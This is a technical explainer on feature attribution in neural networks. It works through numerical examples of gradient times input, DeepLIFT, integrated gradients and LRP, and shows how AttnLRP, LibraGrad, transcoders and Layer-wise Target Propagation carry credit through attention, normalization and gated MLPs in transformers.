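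### Functions that act on one number at a time

A unit's nonlinear function f turns its sum z, which includes the bias, into the activation f(z). If the backward vector's entry above the function is t, the entry below it is t times some factor g. The total stays the same if

t × g × z = t × f(z),

which requires g = f(z)/z when z is not zero.

The ReLU satisfies this with its ordinary derivative, since the derivative and f(z)/z are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z. This is a case of Euler's theorem, by which ∇F·x = d × F(x) if multiplying x by any positive k multiplies F(x) by kᵈ. The ReLU, max pooling and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, all have d = 1. The square function has d = 2, so gradient times input gives twice the correct total. Hesse and colleagues prove that, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients equals gradient times input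 divided by d for all functions that scale this way.

The SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, has no such d. At z = 1, its output is 0.731 but its derivative is 0.928, so using the derivative would raise the total by 0.197. Using the effective slope, f(z)/z, which is 0.731, leaves the total unchanged.

| z | SiLU(z) | Derivative | Derivative × z | Effective slope |
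|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | −0.091 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 3.928 | 1.053 | 4.211 | 0.982 |

At z = −2, the SiLU's derivative is negative, so the derivative times z is positive. This is the wrong sign, because the unit's output is negative.

For the SiLU, the effective slope is the sigmoid of z. Using it means freezing the sigmoid at its value from the forward pass and treating the unit as multiplication by a constant. The derivative also includes the effect of z on the sigmoid, so it is the right choice for predicting the effect of a small change in z. Srinivas and Fleuret keep the derivative and treat the difference, f(z) − f′(z)z, as an implicit bias, which is −0.197 at z = 1.

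### The effective slope in LRP

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's ε rule is the same as gradient times input with the derivative of every nonlinear function replaced by the effective slope. They assumed that ε is small enough to neglect and that the biases receive their share of the relevance.

As with LXT, a developer can therefore implement the rule by changing the backward step at the activation functions and letting the library handle the linear layers. Ancona and colleagues do this in a few lines of code.

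If f(0) = 0, the effective slope is the average derivative between 0 and z, so for smooth functions it approaches f′(0) when z is small. If f(0) is not zero, the effective slope can become very large when z is small. At z = 0.01, a sigmoid outputs 0.5025, so its effective slope is about 50, although its derivative never exceeds 0.25. In tests on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids or softplus functions (another smooth relative of the ReLU, which equals 0.69 at zero). The scores were concentrated on a few pixels, and the researchers suspect that these large slopes were the cause. Treating f(0) as a bias avoids the problem, because the slope is then (f(z) − f(0))/z, which is about 0.25 for the sigmoid at z = 0.01.

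### Flat regions and thresholds

The effective slope preserves the total at a nonlinear function but doesn't return the biases' share to the inputs. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU's effective slope is 0, like its derivative, so x still receives none of the attribution for the output of 1.

Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes the same problem in an image classifier that gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961. The scores from gradient times input summed to only 0.000046. As the image was scaled up from black, the probability rose steeply, then levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness, so the gradient at full brightness was almost zero. The attribution map highlighted pixels under a bridge that seem unrelated to fireboats.

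Some of this flatness probably comes from explaining a probability, which can't rise above 1. Logits can flatten too, but in a ReLU network this requires biases, since without them the logits grow in proportion to brightness. The large differences Hesse and colleagues measured in networks with biases concern logits. On the simpler task of recognizing handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient times input performed about as well as integrated gradients, and concluded that such failures are not common there.

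Biases also cause sudden jumps in the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, gradient times input gives both x and the bias a score of 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but x gets 10.1 and the bias gets −10. They saw a similar effect in a network trained to detect two short patterns in simulated DNA. Gradient-times-input scores rose abruptly once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern well enough, but then differed little between good matches and better ones.

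### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids both problems by measuring slopes between the baseline and the actual input. At a linear layer, it multiplies by the transpose as usual. At a nonlinear function, its Rescale rule uses the factor

g = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′),

where z′ is the value of z on the reference input. If z and z′ are almost equal, it uses the derivative. The input scores are the entries of the resulting backward vector times x − x′. The total of the differences is the same at every layer, because g × (z − z′) = f(z) − f(z′).

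For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so g = (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so the multiplier for x is also 1/2. Multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the function's output. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1, so the score no longer jumps at the threshold.

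DeepLIFT needs a forward pass for the input, another for the reference, and one backward pass. If the network has no biases, the reference is zero, and every nonlinear function satisfies f(0) = 0, then every z′ is zero and g becomes the effective slope. Ancona and colleagues conclude that LRP and DeepLIFT give the same scores under these conditions.

The user still has to choose which output to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit because a complete method has to divide a probability that can't exceed 1 among the inputs. If a sigmoid receives the sum of two inputs, and the first is 100 and the second is 0, the first gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although the first contributes 100 to the sum in both cases.

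The Rescale rule can also give zero attribution to an input that matters jointly with another. A network can compute the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the ReLU's slope is 1, so x₁ gets 3 − 3 = 0 and x₂ gets the whole output of 1. Gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same result. Yet setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

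For such cases, Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles the positive and negative contributions to each unit separately. It measures the effect of the positive contributions once before and once after adding the negative ones, then averages the two effects. It does the same for the negative contributions. Here the contributions to the ReLU are 3 and −1:

- Adding the 3 first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3. Adding it after the −1 raises the output from 0 to 2. The average is 2.5.
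- Adding the −1 first changes nothing. Adding it after the 3 lowers the output from 3 to 2. The average is −0.5.

The score of x₁ is therefore 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and x₂ also gets 0.5. However, RevealCancel can give credit to noise. If a unit stays below its threshold only because positive and negative noise cancel, the rule still calculates the effect of each without the other. On the simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

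### Integrated gradients

In the formula for integrated gradients, α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, F changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. The integral of this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 is both the total change in F and the sum of the scores.

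The gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 when x is below 1 and 0 when x is above 1. Its average from x = 0 to x = 2 is therefore 1/2, so the integrated gradients score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. Every complete method must give this score because there is only one input, so the example isn't evidence for choosing integrated gradients over DeepLIFT.

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. With five points, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average in the example is 0.4 and the score is 0.8, so a fifth of the output is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and add points if the two differ. Each point requires a forward pass and an ordinary backward pass, in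 which the linear layers multiply the gradient by their transposed weight matrices.

Because the scores depend on the whole line, two inputs with the same gradient can get different rankings, which Srinivas and Fleuret consider counterintuitive. For example, take x₁ + 3 min(x₂, 1) with a zero baseline. At (4, 4) the scores are 4 and 3, and at (1.5, 1.5) they are 1.5 and 3. Near both points, the output changes only with x₁. The scores are still reasonable as contributions, because x₂ added 3 to the output in both cases.

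### The chain rule

By the chain rule, multiplying derivatives through a hidden layer gives the same result as differentiating the whole function directly. Slopes measured over finite steps do not generally obey this rule, and Sundararajan and colleagues say this is why DeepLIFT and LRP are not implementation invariant.

The formula given to show that the chain rule fails is misleading. It multiplies the slope from g to h by the slope from h to f, but if f, g and h are single numbers, the change in h cancels and the chain rule holds exactly. The rule can fail only when a function has more than one input, because the total change then doesn't determine how much of it each input caused. DeepLIFT has a chain rule for its multipliers only because it defines the overall multiplier by combining the layers' multipliers, so a different implementation of the same function can give a different result.

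In their counterexample, two networks differ only in where they subtract 1:

- first network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- second network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They differ inside only when x₁ < 1, and then both output 0. At (3, 1) both output 1. With a zero baseline, the scores are:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), first network | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
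| DeepLIFT (Rescale), second network | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, either network | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Gradient times input leaves the remaining −1 with the bias. In the second network, DeepLIFT assigns the whole −1 to x₁, because the 1 is subtracted before x₁ is combined with x₂. In the first network, the 1 is subtracted after they are combined, and the final ReLU, with a slope of 1/2, halves both inputs' contributions.

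DeepLIFT agrees with integrated gradients on the first network because only the final ReLU switches on along the line, and its input grows at a steady rate. In the second network, two ReLUs switch on at different points. Integrated gradients multiplies their slopes at each point before averaging, which gives x₁ a multiplier of 1/2. DeepLIFT computes one overall slope for each ReLU, 2/3 and 1, and multiplies them to get 2/3.

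The difference is often small in practice. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two methods on several image and text tasks, and they recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation. They found an exception in a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together. The Rescale rule does not preserve the total at such products.

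## How are attributions carried back through a transformer?

Transformers multiply activations together in almost every layer. Attention heads multiply vectors by attention weights, normalization multiplies them by a scaling factor, and the MLPs of most current models multiply pairs of activations. All these factors depend on the input. If we freeze enough of them at their values from the forward pass, the rest of the network is linear, and we can carry a vector backward through it using transposes. Attribution methods differ mainly in what they freeze and how they divide the credit for a product among its factors.

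### Down the residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream at that token's position, which starts as the token's embedding. Each block updates this vector by adding the output of its attention heads, which move information between positions, and then the output of its MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector at the final position and computes the logits from it.

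As before, the backward vector starts as the unembedding vector of the chosen token. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) allow any linear function of the logits as a starting point and call it an observable. To study why a model prefers "she" to "he", they subtract one token's unembedding vector from the other's. The inner product of this difference and the final vector is the difference between the two logits, so a component that raises both logits equally gets an attribution of zero.

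If a branch of the block turns x into x + f(x), the total t·(x + f(x)) splits into t·x + t·f(x). So the method copies t back along the skip connection and adds the vector it gets by carrying t back through the branch. Jantsch and colleagues do this twice per block, first for the MLP and then for the attention heads. The score of a head or neuron is the inner product of the vector it adds to the residual stream and the backward vector at that point.

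An older shortcut, direct logit attribution, uses the unembedding vector itself at every layer. This measures a component's direct contribution to the logit but misses its effects through later layers, so the scores are least informative for early layers.

### An attention head with frozen weights

At position i, an attention head assigns a positive weight αᵢⱼ to each position j up to and including i, and these weights sum to 1. The head multiplies each source vector xⱼ by a value matrix V, averages the results using the weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix O. If the weights are frozen, every step is linear, and the backward pass sends the vector αᵢⱼVᵀOᵀtᵢ to source position j, where tᵢ is the backward vector at position i. If several later positions read from the same source, it receives the sum of their vectors.

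Suppose a prompt has two tokens, A and B, with stream vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the product OV is the matrix W₁ of the small network. The head at B puts a weight of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. It adds 0.75×(5, 3) + 0.25×(3, 3) = (4.5, 3) to B's vector, which becomes (5.5, 4). If the unembedding vector is (2, −1) and there is no normalization, the logit is 7, of which the head contributed 6. The transpose of W₁ turns (2, −1) into (2, 1), as before.

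| Route | Vector that arrives | Token's vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A through the head | 0.75×(2, 1) | (3, 1) | 5.25 |
| To B through the head | 0.25×(2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.75 |
| To B along the skip connection | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Sum | | | 7 |

Dunefsky and Cohan leave out the attention weight, which only rescales the vector, and study the transposed matrices alone. The result depends only on the model's parameters, so it is the same for every prompt. For a path through two heads, they apply both heads' transposed matrices, starting with the later head's.

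When the attention weights are frozen, A gets credit for the information the head took from it. The table doesn't explain why the head attended to A. To account for that, a method has to send part of the credit through the attention weights, which means dividing the credit for a product between its two factors, the attention weight and the value.

### Products receive twice their value

Suppose the output is the product ab, with a = 3 and b = 4. The derivative with respect to a is 4 and the derivative with respect to b is 3, so gradient times input gives each factor a score of 12. The scores sum to 24, twice the output of 12. The square function also received double its value because it is a product of two equal factors.

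*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) proves that this doubling occurs for any product of two functions that are each complete when their biases get their own scores. Multiplying the gradient through one factor by a share p and the gradient through the other by 1 − p restores the total. This works for any p, so completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit between the two factors.

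*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), an extension of LRP to transformers, splits the product equally, so a and b each get 6 of the 12. This split follows from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so neither contributes anything without the other, and by symmetry they get equal credit. In the same way, a product of N factors splits into N equal parts. The equal split depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1 for both factors, the product rises from 1 to 12, and the Shapley value gives 5 to a and 6 to b.

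Each entry of an attention head's output is a sum of terms, each an attention weight times an entry of a value vector. AttnLRP first divides the relevance of the sum among its terms in proportion to their size, as in LRP's basic rule, then splits each term's share equally between the weight and the value. Achtibat and colleagues show that some earlier versions of LRP for transformers omitted this split and so doubled the total relevance at every such step.

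Splitting the attribution equally between two factors works only if both can pass on their full halves. Mehri and colleagues prove that if one factor can't, freezing it and sending all the attribution through the other still preserves the total, provided the other is complete.

### Normalization receives nothing

Normalization keeps the size of the stream under control. RMSNorm, used in many recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first and divides by the standard deviation. Both usually multiply each entry by a learned number afterwards. The subtraction and the learned scaling are linear, so transposes can handle them. The division is harder to handle because doubling the input doesn't change the result. This means d = 0 in Euler's theorem, so gradient times input gives scores that sum to zero.

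The vector (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5. If the backward vector above the normalization is (2, −1), the output is (14 − 1)/5 = 2.6.

| Treatment of the denominator | Vector below | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated | (0.036, −0.252) | 0.252, −0.252 | 0 |
| Frozen at 5 | (0.4, −0.2) | 2.8, −0.2 | 2.6 |

Real models add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a tiny part of the total remains. With a variance of 1 and a constant of 10⁻⁶, that part is about a millionth. Every logit is computed from the output of the final normalization, so the scores that ordinary gradient times input assigns to the entries of the last residual vector sum to almost zero, however large the logit is.

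The usual solution is to freeze the denominator, as in the second row. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with a Taylor expansion around zero, while Mehri and colleagues justify it by treating division as multiplication by a frozen reciprocal. Freezing the denominator requires no extra computation.

A result from Dunefsky and Cohan seems to conflict with this. They compared backward vectors computed with and without differentiating through LayerNorm, and the cosine between them was never below 0.998. They also prove that, for a randomly drawn vector, the expected angle between the two is small when the stream has many entries. With 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, their bound is about 4 degrees.

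Both results are correct. Differentiating the denominator removes the backward vector's component along the activation vector. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, this component is typically small, so removing it hardly changes the direction. But the backward vector's inner product with the activation vector comes entirely from this component. Researchers can therefore ignore LayerNorm when they want the direction, to see which concept the model uses, but they have to freeze the denominator when they want scores that add up to the logit.

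### The softmax

An attention weight comes from a query vector at the position that reads and a key vector at the source position. The attention score is their inner product divided by a constant. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the weights. In the two-token example, scores of ln 3 (about 1.10) for A and 0 for B give the weights 0.75 and 0.25.

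If all N scores are zero, the softmax still outputs 1/N for each position. It therefore behaves as if it had a bias, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that an attribution method should let this bias keep part of the relevance. If xᵢ is an attention score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, their rule gives the score a relevance of

xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

This rule is gradient times input, written in terms of relevance. In the example, the head contributed 6 to the logit, 5.25 from A and 0.75 from B. Half of each contribution goes to the values, which leaves the attention weights for A and B with relevances of 2.625 and 0.375. The rule then gives A's attention score a relevance of 1.10×(2.625 − 0.75×3) = 0.41 and B's a relevance of 0. The remaining 2.59 goes to the softmax bias.

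The bracket compares A with the weighted average. With a weight of 1, A's value vector would contribute 7 to the logit and B's would contribute 3. The weighted average is 6, so attending more to A raises the logit. The attention score is itself a product, so its attribution of 0.41 is split equally between B's query and A's key. The input scores are then 2.83 for A and 1.58 for B, which sum to 4.41. When the weights are frozen, the scores are 5.25 and 1.75, which sum to 7.

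The relevance of an individual attention score also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to both scores changes their relevances to 0.79 and −0.38, but leaves the attention weights and the sum of the relevances, 0.41, unchanged.

Some earlier methods kept the total relevance unchanged through the softmax, either by spreading the bias over the attention scores or by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score. A score of zero can then receive relevance, and the next LRP step divides by that zero. On a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, Achtibat and colleagues found relevances with magnitudes up to about 10¹⁵ with both approaches. With AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

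A second way to avoid the instability is to freeze the attention weights and send all the relevance through the values, as in the table for the two-token example. CP-LRP, an earlier method, does this and also freezes the denominators of normalization layers. It conserves the total relevance, apart from biases, but assigns none to queries and keys. On the Everest question, it assigned much of the relevance to the marker that begins every prompt, while AttnLRP highlighted the correct number most strongly.

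Achtibat and colleagues tested which rules matter by starting from CP-LRP and switching to AttnLRP's rules for one kind of layer at a time. For LLaMA 2-7B, they removed tokens in order from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For the question-answering models, they recorded how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer.

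| Model and text | CP-LRP | New rules in attention | Also in gated MLPs | Also in expert routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.09 | 2.50 | none in model |
| LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | 7.85 | 9.49 | 10.93 | none in model |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.90 | 0.94 | none in model | none in model |

Each Mixtral layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a softmax that weights them. More than half of the improvement over CP-LRP on Mixtral comes from the gates and this softmax, so the value-only treatment of attention was not CP-LRP's main weakness there. The scores for the question-answering models rest on the assumption that a model relies only on the words in the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues concede is not quite true.

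In image models, the softmax path matters less. On ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP 6.06 when both used the γ rule in their linear layers. With the ε rule, CP-LRP scored 2.53. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in image models when speed matters.

### LibraGrad

LibraGrad applies these corrections to the gradient itself, so a developer can combine it with any gradient-based method. It changes four steps of the backward pass and leaves the forward pass alone:

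- It freezes the attention weights.
- It freezes the denominators of normalization layers.
- At smooth activation functions such as the SiLU, it uses the effective slope.
- Where an MLP multiplies two branches, it halves the gradient through each.

Mehri and colleagues prove that a transformer with these changes is complete if the biases also get scores. In seven image models, the sum of the scores from Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient decomposition differed from the output by 11.0 on average without LibraGrad and by 0.0 with it.

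They also covered the highest-scoring parts of images first and measured how quickly the classifier failed, giving a deletion score where higher is better. They tested LibraGrad with FullGrad+, which adds up the gradient-times-input maps from every layer and the bias maps. They then removed individual corrections on the image model EVA2-S.

| Corrections in use | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
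| All except activation functions | 71.6 |
| All except products of branches | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except normalization | 49.9 |
| All except attention and normalization | 61.2 |
| None | 48.0 |

Correcting normalization matters most, as its vanishing total suggests. But the corrections interact, so correcting one more step can make the scores worse if another remains uncorrected. With normalization uncorrected, also leaving attention uncorrected raises the score from 49.9 to 61.2. Leaving out the biases' scores lowered the result only from 71.7 to 71.5, although in theory they are needed for completeness.

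Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. On average, LibraGrad improved every gradient-based method they tested, but some individual results got worse. On a set of medical X-rays, for example, it lowered the deletion score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6.

### Backward vectors as features

Scores compress a backward vector into a few numbers, but the vector also shows what a layer reads from the stream. Dunefsky and Cohan treat it as a "feature vector" and compare the vectors for different tasks. If y₁ and y₂ are backward vectors for two observables, their coupling coefficient is

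C = (y₁·y₂) / (y₁·y₁).

If x·y₁ = k and x is otherwise equally likely to point in any direction, the expected value of x·y₂ is kC. For y₁ = (2, 1) and y₂ = (1, 1), C is 3/5, so an input that gives 10 on the first task should give about 6 on the second. This is only an estimate, because real activations aren't spread evenly over all directions. Dunefsky and Cohan used this kind of analysis to show that a model relied on the same features to predict a gendered pronoun and an occupation from a name.

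Their method passes the backward vector through an MLP by taking the gradient at a chosen activation vector. The result describes the MLP near that point and may be quite wrong elsewhere. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024) avoid this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer that they train to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few active units. They call these units features. A feature with encoder vector e, bias b and decoder vector d has activation z = ReLU(e·x + b) and adds z times d to the residual stream.

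To explain why a later feature is active, they start from its encoder vector, e′. Tracing back, they compute a new vector at each step whose inner product with the earlier activations reproduces the attribution:

- For an earlier feature at the same position, the skip connections carry e′ down unchanged. The feature added zd to the stream, so its contribution is z(d·e′).
- For an attention head, they multiply e′ by the transpose of the head's output and value matrices. The inner product of the new vector with the stream at a source position, times the attention weight, is what that position contributed through the head.
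- To continue through an earlier feature, they repeat the procedure from that feature. Since z = e·x + b when it is active, its contribution equals (d·e′)(e·x + b). The next vector is therefore e multiplied by d·e′, and the bias gets a share of its own.

If e′ = (2, −1), d = (1, 0.5) and z = 4, then d·e′ is 1.5 and the earlier feature contributes 4 × 1.5 = 6. The next backward vector is 1.5e.

The 1.5 depends only on the weights, so only the 4 changes with the prompt. If an ordinary MLP were in between, the connection would vary with the prompt too. Because the transcoder's connections depend only on the weights, researchers can read them without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the transposed embedding matrix by the encoder vector, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky",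 "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish surnames. Even a strong connection contributes nothing on a prompt where the earlier feature is inactive.

The number of paths grows at each step, so the procedure keeps only the largest contributions and combines them into a graph. The remaining paths don't account for the full activation. The trace also describes the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP.

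The attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025 extend this approach to larger language models. The method uses transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, and it freezes attention weights and normalization denominators, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear for a given prompt. Extra nodes represent the difference between the transcoders' output and that of the original MLPs.

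### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation, a method by Jantsch and colleagues, keeps the original MLPs and sends credit through every factor. ICML lists the work as *Dual Path Attribution*. The title refers to content paths, which carry information, and control paths, which regulate how much of it gets through.

The method freezes the denominators of the normalization layers, then treats each product as several paths. On each path, it varies one factor and freezes the others. In a gated MLP, a neuron computes two numbers from its input, s and v, and outputs SiLU(s) × v. The content path freezes SiLU(s) and goes back through v. The control path freezes v and goes back through s, with the effective slope in place of the SiLU's derivative. With s = 1 and v = 4, the neuron outputs 0.731 × 4 = 2.92, and each path alone would return the whole 2.92. The method therefore multiplies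 the paths by weights that sum to one. (The formula for the control path in the paper's main text omits the factor v. The appendix includes it, and the total comes out right only with it.)

An attention head has three paths, through the values, the queries and the keys, and their weights also sum to one. The default weights are 0.5 for the values, 0.25 each for the queries and keys, and 0.5 for each path in the MLP. Splitting every product equally gives these same weights. The method also treats the softmax as AttnLRP does, so it gives the same scores in the two-token example, 2.83 and 1.58.

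Jantsch and colleagues write the vector that reaches the input as f⁻¹(t), where f stands for the layers in between. Like their "linearized inverse" of each block, this vector is a gradient, not an inverse, and is computed as a weighted sum of transposes.

To test the input scores, they replaced token embeddings with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. Removing the highest-scoring tokens should destroy the prediction, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. The overall score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored best on all three datasets:

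| Method | Short facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention weights in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights averaged over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |

Other methods outscored the new method in some tests. On film reviews with Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged attention weights scored 31.9 to its 26.3. On short facts with Qwen3-4B, DePass scored 20.5 to its 15.8.

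They ran the same test on attention heads and MLP neurons, removing and restoring these components. They used the short facts and indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A score above 100 means the model gave the answer a higher probability with only some of its components than with all of them, because the missing ones had been lowering it. In the table, "head activity" means ranking attention heads by the size of their activations.

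| Model | Short facts | Best other method | Names | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 123.5 | 92.8 (head activity) | 86.9 | 92.9 (head activity) |
| Llama-2-7B | 136.5 | 120.8 (attribution patching) | 127.2 | 90.9 (head activity) |
| Qwen3-4B | 104.4 | 72.0 (head activity) | 54.9 | 82.5 (head activity) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 187.6 | 70.0 (head activity) | 126.9 | 76.4 (head activity) |
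| Mistral-7B | 143.8 | 107.7 (attribution patching) | 172.2 | 104.5 (attribution patching) |
| GPT-2 Large | 191.1 | 230.7 (attribution patching) | 112.3 | 142.0 (attribution patching) |

Attribution patching, which multiplies gradients by activations, beats the new method only on GPT-2 Large, the only model here without gated MLPs. This would be expected if much of the new method's advantage comes from splitting the gates' products, but one model is weak evidence. The new method scores lower on names with Llama-3.1-8B, but Jantsch and colleagues point out that it finds the most important components sooner. Restoring about 0.001% of the components raised the probability of the correct name above 140% of its original value. The probability then fell as they restored components that work against that name.

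The difficulty arises partly because the method explains a logit, while the test measures a probability. A head that lowers the wrong name's logit raises the probability of the right name without changing the right name's logit, so the method attributes nothing to that head. Starting from the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors, as *Observable Propagation* does, would include such a head.

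Because zeroed activations may never occur in normal use, Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching. They scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B both ways on 200 of the name sentences. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and the two lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 70%. Among the heads with a real effect, the signs always agreed and the rank correlation was 0.905. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

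The single backward pass is also fast on other models. On Mistral-7B, it took 171 seconds for the reading-comprehension questions, compared with 9,604 for activation patching and 10,809 for DePass. Its peak memory was slightly higher, at 16.2 gigabytes compared with 14.0 and 14.8, because the method stores the activations of the forward pass.

### How much of the total survives

Jantsch and colleagues measured how far the sum of the input scores was from the logit on 200 of the short facts. The normalized error was 0.73 for their method, 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the gradient alone. If the normalization divides by the logit, as the name of the measure suggests, a method that gave every token a score of zero would have an error of 1. Gradient times input does no better, and their method still leaves most of the logit unassigned.

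The paper describes the loss at the softmax as small, about 2.3% per layer. But Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the experiments, has 32 layers. If each loses 2.3% of the original logit, the total loss is about 74%, which matches the error of 0.73.

Putting all the weight on the content paths preserves more of the total, because nothing goes through the softmax and gets lost there. But on the names task with Llama-3.1-8B, this setting scored only 30.0, compared with 87.7 for the default in the same experiment. On film reviews it scored 27.4, compared with 38.3. The split between the MLP's two paths affects the names score even more, although any weights that sum to one preserve the total at that step. Putting all the weight on the content path gave 45.0, and putting 90% on the control path gave 153.4.

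## Do attributions that add up predict what happens when a part is removed?

Scores can predict the effect of an intervention without adding up. Layer-wise Target Propagation leaves most of the logit unassigned, yet its scores for attention heads correlate at 0.80 with the effects of patching those heads. Scores can also add up exactly but predict the effects badly. In a linear network, the basic method's scores both add up and predict the effects.

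### The exact case

In a linear network without biases, setting an activation to zero changes the output by exactly the activation's score. The output equals t·a at every layer, and the backward vector t depends only on the weights, so zeroing one activation removes its term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. In the small network with x = (3, 1), the output is 7. Zeroing x₁, which has a score of 6, lowers it to 1, and zeroing h₁, which has a score of 10, lowers it to −3. Biases don't affect this result, because they add the same constant before and after the removal.

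Scores from the same layer also predict the effect of removing several activations at once, but scores from different layers do not. Removing both x₁ and h₁ lowers the output by 10, not 16, because x₁ acts only through h₁. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives the same warning about attention heads in successive layers.

Researchers often replace an activation with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resampling) rather than with zero. In a linear network, scores that use the replacement value as their baseline also predict these effects exactly, but they can rank the activations differently. Suppose h₁ averages 4 over a dataset and h₂ averages 0. On one input, zeroing h₁ lowers the output by 10 and zeroing h₂ raises it by 3, so h₁ has the larger effect. Replacing h₁ with its average lowers the output by only 2, which makes h₂'s effect the larger one,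 since h₂'s average is 0 and replacing it still raises the output by 3.

Switching between zero, mean and resampled replacement values can also reverse the ranking of methods that search for circuits, the small subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues for this finding.

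### When the rest of the network responds

Attribution methods for transformers freeze normalization denominators and often attention weights, but removing a part changes both. In the normalization example, the vector (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5, and freezing it gives the entries scores of 2.8 and −0.2. Zeroing the second entry barely changes the root mean square, so the output rises by 0.23, close to the predicted 0.2. Zeroing the first entry, which makes up most of the vector, shrinks the root mean square to 0.71. This enlarges the remaining entry after normalization, and the output falls by 4.01 instead of the predicted 2.8.

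In the two-token attention example, token A has an attribution of 5.25 with frozen attention weights and 2.83 under AttnLRP. If zeroing A's vector also makes its attention score zero, the attention weights become equal and the logit falls from 7 to 2.5. If we instead mask A so that the head can't attend to it, all the weight moves to B and the logit falls to 4. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by 4.5 or 3, depending on the method.

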